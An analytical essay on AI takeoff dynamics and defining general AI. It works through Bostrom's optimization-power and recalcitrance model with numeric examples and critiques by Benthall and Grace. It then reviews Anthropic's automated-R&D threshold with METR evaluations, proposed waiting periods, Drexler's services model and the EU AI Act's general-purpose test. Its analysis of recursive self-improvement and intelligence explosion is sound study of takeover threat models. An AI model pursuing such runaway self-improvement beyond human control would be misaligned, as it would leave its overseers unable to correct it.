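Bostrom expresses a system's rate of improvement as "optimization power", meaning design effort weighted by its quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At the crossover, the system begins to contribute more than the other two combined. Bostrom warns that the relation is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms, but an invented example can show how it behaves.

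Suppose people supply a steady 100 units of effort and the AI supplies I units, the amount of useful work it can do on itself. Total effort is 100 + I. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much as people do, so I = 100 and total effort is 200. If resistance at that point is 20, I is rising by 200 ÷ 20 = 10 units a month. Its growth after that depends on how resistance changes as the AI improves.

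| Resistance | Monthly growth in I | At I = 100 | At I = 200 | At I = 1,000 | Time from I = 100 to I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to I | I × (100 + I) ÷ 2,000 | 10 | 30 | 550 | 1 year |
| Constant | (100 + I) ÷ 20 | 10 | 15 | 55 | Under 3 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 5 × (100 + I) ÷ I | 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 12 years |
| Rises with I squared | 500 × (100 + I) ÷ I² | 10 | 3.75 | 0.55 | 70 years |

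With constant resistance, growth is exponential. If resistance rises in proportion to I, the extra effort and the extra resistance nearly cancel out, and growth approaches a steady 5 units a month. If resistance rises with the square of I, the AI keeps improving, but ever more slowly. At I = 1,000 the AI does 91% of the work in every row of the table, so passing the crossover does not by itself imply an explosion.

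More generally, suppose that the AI supplies nearly all the effort and that resistance is proportional to I to the power p. The rate of growth is then proportional to I to the power 1 − p. If p is above 1, growth slows down. If p is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates but is slower than exponential. If p is below 0, growth is faster than exponential, and the formula gives an infinite value of I after a finite time.

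Bostrom imagines a system whose capability doubles every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, which implies that resistance to improvement falls as capability rises. Once the system reaches the crossover and its own effort adds to the human effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system becomes a thousand times as capable just under 18 months after the crossover, and at 18 months the formula reaches infinity. Bostrom notes that the assumption about resistance would fail before then, as the system approached the physical limits of computing.

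The change at the crossover is gradual in Bostrom's relation, although he writes that it changes the dynamic fundamentally. With constant resistance, total effort in the example doubles about every 14 months from the start, when the AI contributes nothing, and keeps doubling at that rate after the crossover. Somebody who saw only the rate of progress could not tell when the crossover happened.

A change that brings the crossover closer can also slow progress. Suppose a company's AI supplies 80 units of effort and its researchers supply 100. If the company dismissed the researchers, it would pass the crossover that day, but its total effort would fall from 180 to 80. If it doubled its research staff instead, the crossover would rise to I = 200 and progress would speed up. The speed of AI progress depends on total effort and resistance, and the AI's share of the effort determines neither.

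Yudkowsky came to see the issue similarly. In a later paper on Good's argument, he identified the key question as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intellectual work a system gets by using its existing work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

### Whether resistance would rise

Bostrom expected resistance to improvement to be low around the human level. A project with a human-level program could run more copies of it, or run it faster, by buying more computers. The program could also quickly absorb centuries of human writing from the internet. Better algorithms might follow quickly if a single missing insight had been holding back an otherwise ready system. Effort would rise at the same time, first because a promising system would attract money and researchers, and later because the system would work on improving itself. He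 concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he did not rule out the latter. For instance, the first human-level system might need supercomputers so expensive that nobody could cheaply multiply its hardware by a thousand.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) argues the opposite, that a system is likely to make its easiest improvements first and then have to search longer for each remaining one. If both effort and resistance increase linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate, as in the example above. Benthall writes that the rate approaches this limit from below, but that depends on the numbers. When people supply much of the early effort, as in the example, growth starts faster and slows to the limit. Growth becomes linear in both cases, so his conclusion still holds.

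Bostrom does discuss the possibility of rising resistance, although Benthall writes that he does not mention it. Bostrom also makes the same point as Benthall about easy improvements running out, but he argues that a fast takeoff could happen even if resistance rises moderately, provided that effort rises quickly enough. They therefore disagree about whether effort or resistance rises faster, and neither has measurements that could settle it.

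Instead of measurements, Benthall offers an analysis of prediction, on the grounds that a system which cannot get better at predicting cannot get much more intelligent. He models an ideal predictor. It starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to different hypotheses before it sees any data, and it updates these by Bayes' rule as data comes in. Such a system has four ways to improve:

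- It can calculate the updates more accurately, but no more accurately than perfectly.
- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It might change its prior, but it has no intelligent way of doing so, because the prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data.
- It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

Benthall infers that a system cannot cause an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own algorithms and would need faster hardware and better data. These would probably become harder to get as the system improved.

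Benthall does not call his argument decisive. The limits he describes are real, but his analysis does not show how far away they are. A program that runs a thousand times slower than its hardware allows has plenty of room to improve before it reaches the limit. The point about priors is also weaker for a system that designs its successor, because it can test which designs learn well and give the successor a better start. Like Mahoney's theorem about programs that write programs, the argument is strongest for a system cut off from the world, whereas AI companies constantly buy chips and collect data.

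### Grace's objections

Grace set out Bostrom's argument for a fast or moderate takeoff in ten steps and supplied some assumptions it seemed to need, though she did not think the argument held. In the argument, when AI reaches the human level, the effort to improve it rises and resistance to improvement holds steady or falls. The system then either grows explosively or soon reaches the crossover. After that, its effort rises with its ability, resistance does not increase much, and it becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.

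Grace considers the step from a human-level system to the crossover the most controversial. She gives the example of Google improving its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. Google's employees use the search engine too, so the improvement helps them make the next one. But if they spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working time, they save only 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. To come near the crossover, Google would have to provide most of what its employees rely on, including organising their thoughts and driving their cars. AI companies are better placed because their staff can use the product for programming and research, but the feedback still stays small until the product does most of what the company needs to make it.

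She accepted that a human-level AI would attract more effort, but many projects do so without ever growing large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of what they need. The argument depends on either extraordinary growth in effort or an unusually low crossover, and she found it too qualitative to establish either. The economist Robin Hanson similarly doubted that a single project could quickly match the world's capacity. She also summarises Kevin Kelly's criticism that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes soon hold it back.

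Her objection to Bostrom's sources of low resistance has held up especially well. A human-level AI that could read very fast would learn a lot from the internet, but she asked why it would not already have read most of it on the way to the human level. Similarly, if more computers are cheap and helpful, the project has probably bought them already. Developers did train language models on enormous amounts of text, using very large numbers of chips, while the models were still far less able than people.

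One participant in the reading group replied that a system's ability to use such resources might jump, because perhaps a program below the human level cannot really read at all. He conceded that the jump itself would then need explaining. A human-level system might also earn or steal the money for more hardware, but that would matter only to a small project, not to one with a government behind it. Another reply was that Bostrom's point does not depend on the order of events. If a system already has superhuman speed and knowledge when its quality of thought reaches the human level, it will be superhuman overall from that moment. This may well be right, but such a system has already used up its easy advantages, so the argument gives no reason to expect a burst of growth afterwards.

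Grace also looked for evidence that more effort speeds up a technology. She chose renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of progress. A reader suggested genome sequencing as a counterexample, because costs fell very quickly after the Human Genome Project brought money into a field with several promising methods. The two cases show that the response to extra effort can differ a great deal between fields, but they are not enough to establish how AI research would respond.

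### Whether a model trained on its own critiques qualifies

In December 2025, participants in an online discussion argued over whether seed AI already existed. One side cited Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 for its Claude models. The model writes an answer, criticises it using a list of principles and revises it, and the developers then train the model on the results. Claude's judgements of its own work therefore change its weights, which on this view already counts as a digital mind improving a digital mind, if slowly.

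Some replied that people do too much of the work, since they choose the principles, design the training and check that the results are better. This would disqualify Claude under the narrower meaning that "seed AI" has in online forums, but not under Yudkowsky's definition.

Another objection was that Claude's improvement since 2022 proves very little. Language models were already improving quickly because people were making them larger, and Claude might have improved just as fast without criticising itself. Showing that the feedback matters would require comparing Claude's progress with its progress without that feedback. The original poster believed that most fast-moving AI projects would slow down if their developers removed all such feedback loops. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because the discussion included no experiment to test it.

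Critics also expected the gains to level off. Training adjusts a network's weights, but people choose the network's size and design the training method and the chips. With these fixed, a model can presumably learn only so much from its own corrections. One participant thought improvement without this limit would require something like a model rewriting the training method or designing better chips, and noted that only a little of this had happened. The reply was that nobody knows how close the weights of existing models are to holding as much as they can.

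The most important objection was that self-criticism improves the model without improving the process that improves it. A model that learns to notice its mistakes gets better at solving problems, but the process would be recursive only if the model applied that skill to AI research, such as research on self-correction. The defence was that any system that uses the quality of its outputs to improve later ones has a recursive structure, and that the rest is a matter of degree.

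The defence is partly right, because a better model is probably a better critic, and a better critic gives the next round of training a better signal. The improver does improve to that extent. But criticism is one component among many, so by Yudkowsky's analysis the further gains should stay small. Constitutional AI therefore has some of the structure of a seed AI but is not near the crossover. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it automates one feedback loop within a larger process that people run.

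One participant suggested that Anthropic as a whole, including its models, staff, software and hardware, might count as the equivalent of a seed AI. Without its researchers it would not count, because the models lacked research taste, or good judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Others thought that enough scale might make up for this once models could keep learning after training.

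### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has to take a position on how far its models can do AI research because its Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do, and includes a threshold for automated AI research and development. In version 3 of the policy, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. When Anthropic published version 3.1, it explained that the wording could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive.

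*Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes two ways to reach the threshold in version 3.1. The first is that a model could replace an entire set of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that automating research could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace.

According to the notes, making researchers about four times as productive would not double the pace of progress, because returns diminish. In the earlier example, doubling the effort doubled the rate of improvement. If the rate rose only with the square root of effort, doubling it would take four times the effort, and if returns diminished faster than that, it would take more than four times. Suppose that returns do diminish faster, that people still supply 100 units of effort, and that the AI now brings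 the total to 400. The AI is doing three-quarters of the work, well past the crossover, but the pace of AI progress has not doubled.

For most of 2026, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold, but often on weak grounds. In February it published a risk report covering models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

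By April, Anthropic's automated R&D tasks had become too easy to show the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. *Autonomy Threat Models* records that the model beat the best human performance on every one of the R&D tasks. The company therefore had to rely more on other evidence, including an internal survey of 18 people. It still concluded that the model did not pose the risk in question, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

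The kinds of mistake that models made are the most informative evidence from these months. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to R&D. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks, but judged it likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier R&D projects over several weeks.

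Poor choices about what to measure are failures of research taste. They suggest that Mythos 5 belonged to the stage where AI does much of the work but progress still depends on people's ideas. One open-ended task is weak evidence for this, but it is more direct evidence than a count of solved problems or lines of code.

Anthropic's own conclusions were firmer. In June, it placed Mythos 5 "well below" its human engineers in AI R&D and said the model's abilities were on the expected trend. It found that Claude Opus 5, whose abilities in this area were comparable, was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic then changed the threshold again, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version among the changes to its policy. In September, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 well below its researchers and engineers.

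These statements mostly compare a model with a member of staff. That comparison is relevant to whether the model could replace staff, but much less relevant to the crossover. A model that cannot do any researcher's whole job might still supply more than half of the total effort by doing the parts it is good at very quickly and in many copies. The comparison also does not measure how much the model speeds up research. That would require comparing similar research done with and without the model, which staff surveys and benchmark scores do not do.

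By autumn, the external assessment had become more tentative. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and published its summary on 9 November. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D but thought it unlikely.

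Two things limit the weight of that assessment. METR based it on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, before finishing a fuller study of research at the company that drew on much more internal information. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, did not accept the company's own position on the model and discussed Anthropic's treatment of this risk under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

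### A waiting period between models

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, once the threshold is reached, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims it calls "ambitious but achievable". Reaching the threshold would not by itself oblige the company to stop. Its commitment on chemical and biological weapons is more specific, because it promises to maintain at least a defined level of protection whatever its competitors do.

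In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Among other rules for the leading AI companies, he outlined a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A wait of this kind would limit how fast the feedback could run. Suppose that each model takes half as long to build as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on. Without a wait, any number of generations would fit into two years. With a 90-day wait after each model, no more than about four could fit into a year, and with a 60-day wait about six, however good the models became at research. Progress could still be very fast, since four doublings in a year make a sixteenfold gain. People and older models could also keep working during the wait. A company could make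 many small improvements to a model or its harness without producing a "much stronger" one, so the wait's effect would depend a good deal on how the law defined that phrase.

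## Single-purpose systems, general-purpose systems and collections of systems

A system can pass the crossover without being general. A forecast of when a general system will outperform humans therefore needs one standard for generality and another for how well the system does each task.

Most of the famous AI programs before language models performed at a high level but had very little breadth. MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. Deep Blue played chess. Making either program better at its task would not have made it broader. The first large language models were broad but performed at a low level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. A forecaster who calls a system general only once it is excellent at everything is forecasting its level, and the system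 may have been broad for years before it reaches that level.

### The program that passed IQ tests

A test score shows how well a system does the tasks in the test. It is evidence of breadth only if systems that do well on those tasks usually do well on others too. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program that could pass the tests without having any such breadth. The program was about 960 lines of code, from an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

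The program used keywords to identify the type of question. If words such as "number" and "sequence" came with a list of digits, it checked the list against standard patterns, such as adding the same amount each time or summing the previous two numbers. For questions that ask for letters to complete one word and begin the next, as "se" turns "wi" and "nt" into "wise" and "sent", it tried every possibility in a list of 25,143 words. It had no method for questions about pictures, directions or the odd one out, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for guessing on those. They also reformatted most of the questions before entering them.

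The program scored above the human average of 100 on eight of twelve tests, with a best score of 112.5. It scored 59, 60 and 84 on three others, which brought its overall average down to 96.27. It did best on tests of mathematics and patterns, and did poorly on general knowledge and language.

An IQ test works for people because their mental abilities tend to be correlated. Somebody who is good at continuing number series can usually follow a conversation or find an unfamiliar address, although the test checks neither. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that this correlation holds for the human population. Machines have no comparable population, and a programmer can build a machine that gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

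The program also passed tests it had not seen before, because its rules covered the kinds of questions they contained. New questions of familiar kinds are therefore not enough to reveal breadth. Sanghi and Dowe expected the program to fail any test with an unusual format, whereas a person would understand most of the questions. Examiners could choose only questions that machines get wrong, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test separates people from current machines without measuring intelligence, and it needs replacing whenever the machines improve.

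Test scores are harder to interpret for language models. Developers don't write rules for IQ questions into them, and a model that answers such questions can also discuss the news or write a program. But developers can train a model on the kinds of questions a test contains, which again makes its score poor evidence of its other abilities. To interpret a score, one has to know what the system was built and trained to do.

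### Whether predicting language is enough

Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models became general several years ago. With Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, he made the case in a 2023 essay. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, list five kinds of generality in the models of the time:

- They covered any topic that people had written about online.
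- They performed many kinds of task, such as summarising, translating and explaining.
- Some handled images and sound as well as text.
- They worked in dozens of human languages and could also write computer code.
- They could learn a new task from the user's instructions.

The argument depends mostly on the last of these. A user can make up a type of puzzle, such as finding "equiantonyms", or opposites with the same number of letters, and the model will attempt it from a description or a few examples. This is called in-context learning, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use it to distinguish general systems from narrow ones. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers had in mind, however many there are, while a general one also does tasks they never imagined. The IQ program was narrow by this standard, because someone had to write more code for each new type of question.

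They compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could already program it for any kind of calculation, and later computers improved on that design. On this view, the models of 2023 are already general, and better models will be more so.

Their claim covers only information tasks that people can do, that someone can pose and answer in ordinary language, and that have measurable results. It excludes physical work and anything nobody knows how to score. They claim only that the models were competent at these tasks, a much lower standard than outperforming people.

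In 2026, Agüera y Arcas described to Musser how language models come to have broad abilities. Predicting the next word is a single task, like playing chess, but text covers so many subjects that a model must learn much more than grammar to predict it well. Predicting the last line of a worked sum takes some arithmetic, and predicting how a sentence about a collapsed bridge continues takes some knowledge of bridges. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes much broader ability possible.

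Musser objects that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Language in humans is therefore a separate faculty, and mastering it need not bring these other abilities with it. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities do not separate cleanly.

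The neurological evidence shows that people can reason without language, whereas the claim about models is that a machine that learns to predict language well also learns to reason. The objection therefore removes one reason to expect the two abilities to occur together in machines, but it does not show that they occur separately. Evidence from the models themselves is more relevant, and in 2023 it was mixed. Predicting language had clearly produced breadth, but performance varied a lot from task to task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes, and they warned that people tend to overestimate the intelligence of anything that writes fluently.

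The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the essay within about a week. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed it in a long tradition of breathless predictions. He believed that robust AI would also need machinery for manipulating symbols by explicit rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered this kind of criticism in the essay. They argued that a definition of AGI should not specify how a system must work, because its construction is irrelevant if it passes a good test, and that researchers should improve any test that is bad.

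### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, rejects the idea of general intelligence. He said in a December 2025 podcast that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops this argument.

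Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. They answer that human survival required these abilities, and that we count them as "general" because they are ours. The second is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Their main counterexample is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, so his play shows roughly how far people can adapt to the game. Yet it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better, so Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people. They conclude that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

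Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every possible environment. Hassabis accepts that no finite system can do this and that any practical system must specialise to some extent. He calls a system general if its basic design could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks that both human brains and large AI models roughly meet this standard. He added that he was impressed that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess.

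Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people are not general in that sense either, because with finite time, memory and attention, a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that takes 60 yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or no must cover 2⁶⁰ combinations of facts. Storing an arbitrary rule of this kind takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 144 million gigabytes, so almost none of these rules would fit in a brain or in any language model.

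But almost all of those rules are also patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. A standard that every finite system fails by an enormous margin cannot distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because an ordinary computer running a suitable learning program would also meet it if it had unlimited time and memory. Forecasters need to compare the breadth of real systems. Some critics of LeCun make roughly this point, according to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025). They argue that people are generalists compared with machines like calculators, even if people are not the best at everything.

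The claim that specialised systems perform better is more substantial than the dispute about the word. Goldfeder and colleagues support it with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method works best on every problem. They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy does better if it uses that energy on a few tasks, and that tasks learned together can interfere with one another. Their example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins and which set a new standard of accuracy. They doubt that a system asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either task.

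The theorem gives Goldfeder and colleagues less support than it seems to. It gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern, while real tasks share a lot of structure. Reading well helps with both law and medicine, for example, so effort spent on one partly helps with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Only experiments can show how often it helps more than it hurts, and the answer probably differs between fields such as chess and contract law.

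Even if specialised systems always outperform general ones, this has little bearing on when a general system will outperform humans. At chess, for example, a general system only has to beat people, who by LeCun's own account are terrible at the game, rather than the best chess engine. The specialisation argument may help developers decide what to build, but it does not show that a general system will stay below the human level.

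Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as an alternative to AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Despite their emphasis on specialisation, this goal is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. The main difference is that the system must be able to learn each task but need not have mastered them all already.

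Hassabis defended the concept, but Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he still called AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

### What counts as one system

Goldfeder and colleagues note that some large models are specialised internally. For each input, they use only the part of their network that suits the task. Users see one broad system, but an engineer could describe it as many narrow systems with a switch that selects between them. Anyone who wants to date the first general system therefore has to decide where one system ends and another begins, and there are at least three reasonable ways to do this.

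| What counts as the system | What a test then measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights, with only the software needed to run them | What the model can do unaided | People rarely use models this way |
| A model with its harness | What a user can get done | The result depends on who built the harness |
| Many services that together cover the tasks | What the technology as a whole can do | Somebody or something has to choose and combine the services |

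Suppose a language model plays chess badly on its own but is superhuman when its harness lets it run a chess engine. Both descriptions are accurate, but a forecaster who counts the superhuman result has to count the engine as part of the system every time. A forecaster who combines the best results from different harnesses, or credits a released model with what a different, unreleased one achieved, is describing a system that nobody has built.

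Researchers can make comparisons between models fairer by using the same harness for each. *Defining AI Agents* describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks with one standard harness and records differences in cost. This helps show which of two models is better, but it may underestimate both, since a standard harness is unlikely to be the best one for either.

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a compromise in which testers can learn about a model's breadth by examining it inside several systems, and still attribute the breadth to the model. EU lawmakers regulate models, but part of what makes a model general is that developers can build it into many different products.

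### Comprehensive AI Services

The collection of services has its own theory. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that forecasters had concentrated too much on a single artificial mind that pursues goals of its own. He started from what AI systems do in practice, which is perform tasks for people, or provide services. His model is called Comprehensive AI Services, and its path to general intelligence has four steps:

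1. Developers build AI services for particular tasks, such as translation.
2. AI research and development also consists of tasks, so developers gradually automate those as well.
3. Automated research produces better AI services, including better services for doing research, and progress accelerates.
4. The services eventually cover nearly every task, because one of the things they can do is develop a new service when somebody needs it.

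The last step makes the collection general and not just large. A fixed set of a thousand services would be narrow by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard because it would fail at tasks its makers had not foreseen, a limit that doesn't apply to a collection that can build the missing service. Drexler wrote on a workshop slide that "Automated service development is general intelligence", and said that the C (comprehensive) in CAIS, the model's initials, corresponds to the G (general) in AGI.

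In this model, AI technology as a whole improves recursively without any seed AI. Each service might stay as its developers made it, while research services help produce better replacements. Drexler expected that agents able to modify themselves extensively would probably appear only in a world that already had general, superintelligent-level services, and that such agents would be less useful by then.

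One criticism, made in an online discussion, is that the model underestimates the demand for a single general agent. Even if services could do all the productive work in an economy, someone who simply wanted more money would pay a great deal for an agent that could earn it in any way it found, with little supervision. If so, companies would build such agents.

Language models only partly fit Drexler's theory. One model can do many kinds of tasks, where a reader of the theory might have expected thousands of separate specialists, though Drexler allowed for broad services as well as narrow ones. A later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, applies the same framework to language models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A model that hands work to tools and other models is quite close to that description.

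### Why the dates can differ

Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a summary of Drexler's model, describes services that surpass human abilities before any single general agent exists. The date when AI first collectively outperforms humans would then differ from the date when a general system first does.

Suppose that there are 100 kinds of task, and that the standard is to beat skilled adults at 90 of them. Three systems beat skilled adults at 40, 35 and 30 kinds, with some overlap, and together cover 92. The systems have collectively met the standard, but the best single system has mastered fewer than half of the 90 kinds required. The date when AI systems collectively meet the standard can never be later than the date when a single system does, because that system is part of the collection. The gap between the dates is large if the systems are good at different things, and disappears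 if one system does everything that the others do.

The gap also depends on what counts as one system. Someone could write a program that routes each request to the right one of the three specialists. If the combination counts as a single system, it meets the standard immediately, although no part has become more capable. This is a good reason to add a second condition, such as handling kinds of task that its builders did not anticipate. A simple switch between three specialists would fail that condition, but a collection that can develop new services might pass.

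Covering the tasks one at a time is also easier than doing a job that combines them. A lawyer who interviews a client remembers the details when drafting the contract. Separate services would have to pass those details along, and some might get lost. The collection could therefore beat people at each task and still do the whole job worse than a person would.

"Collectively" can also refer to the total amount of work that AI does. In that sense, AI collectively outperforms humans after the first general system does, rather than before. For example, a single system might outperform the median adult at every task while its owners have only enough computers to run a thousand copies. All AI together would then still do far less work than humanity does.

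### The legal test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that developers can integrate into many other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. *Recital 97* distinguishes models from AI systems, so the Act uses the first of the three boundaries.

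The definition does not specify how many tasks are enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a test that companies can apply more easily. A model probably qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- Its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or FLOP. These are the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs, and the total is a measure of training compute.
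- It can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a billion weights would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised this to 10²³ because the models below that level in its list of examples came from academic and non-profit groups, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the law was meant for.

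The second condition is based on much the same idea as Agüera y Arcas's argument. The Commission says that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities.

Neither condition is decisive, as the Commission's own examples show.

| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets both conditions? | General-purpose model? |
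|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Text model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Model that only generates music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Model that only predicts the weather | 10²⁴ | No | No |

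In each case, whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can perform. Compute and type of output only create a presumption. A model that meets both criteria can still be excluded if its range of tasks is narrow, and a model below the compute threshold still counts if it is in fact general. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

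Compute measures how much calculation went into training, whether for one task or thousands. Among models trained on broad collections of text, more compute usually means better performance over a wider range of tasks, but compute is much less informative for comparing a language model with a chess program. It also doesn't account for improvements in training methods, which let developers get the same ability from less compute. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and uses it mainly because companies can estimate it easily.

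Testing what models can do would be more direct, but the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" for this during the consultation, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Burden and colleagues nevertheless propose a test of ability in four areas, which are attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They leave open how to combine the results, and the choice of method can greatly change the overall score. A model that scored 90, 90, 90 and 10 would have an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, of only 30.

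The test in European law does not compare models with humans, so a model can be general-purpose while doing most of its tasks much worse than a person. The Act has a higher category for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the comparison there is with the most advanced existing models, not with people.

Under a rough rule that the guidelines also give, a company that adapts somebody else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Building a new harness involves no training, so the rule would not cover it even if the harness raised the system's scores as much as a new model would.

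## Criteria based on learning and mental abilities

The EU's legal test measures a model's breadth without comparing it with people. Alan Turing's imitation game compares a machine with a person and lets the judge choose the topics. GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute version, but people have argued for decades about what passing would prove.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews the main criticisms of the Turing test. Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could pass without real intelligence, for instance by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Nobody could build such a table in practice, and the same complaint applies to any test of outward behaviour. A more common criticism is that an intelligent machine could fail. To pass, it needs a detailed model of how people think and type, and it may have to fake spelling mistakes and hide its skill at arithmetic.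 In one contest, a judge mistook a person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

Two later tests use practical tasks. In the coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar home and works out how to make coffee. Success would show that it can see, move and apply common sense in a new kitchen, but developers could train a robot on thousands of kitchens without making it good at anything else. Failure might only mean that it had clumsy hands. Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. A degree covers many subjects over several years, so it is better evidence of breadth. But a system that already knew the material from its training could pass the exams without learning anything in class. (Nils Nilsson's employment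 test extends the idea from degrees to jobs.)

### Universal intelligence

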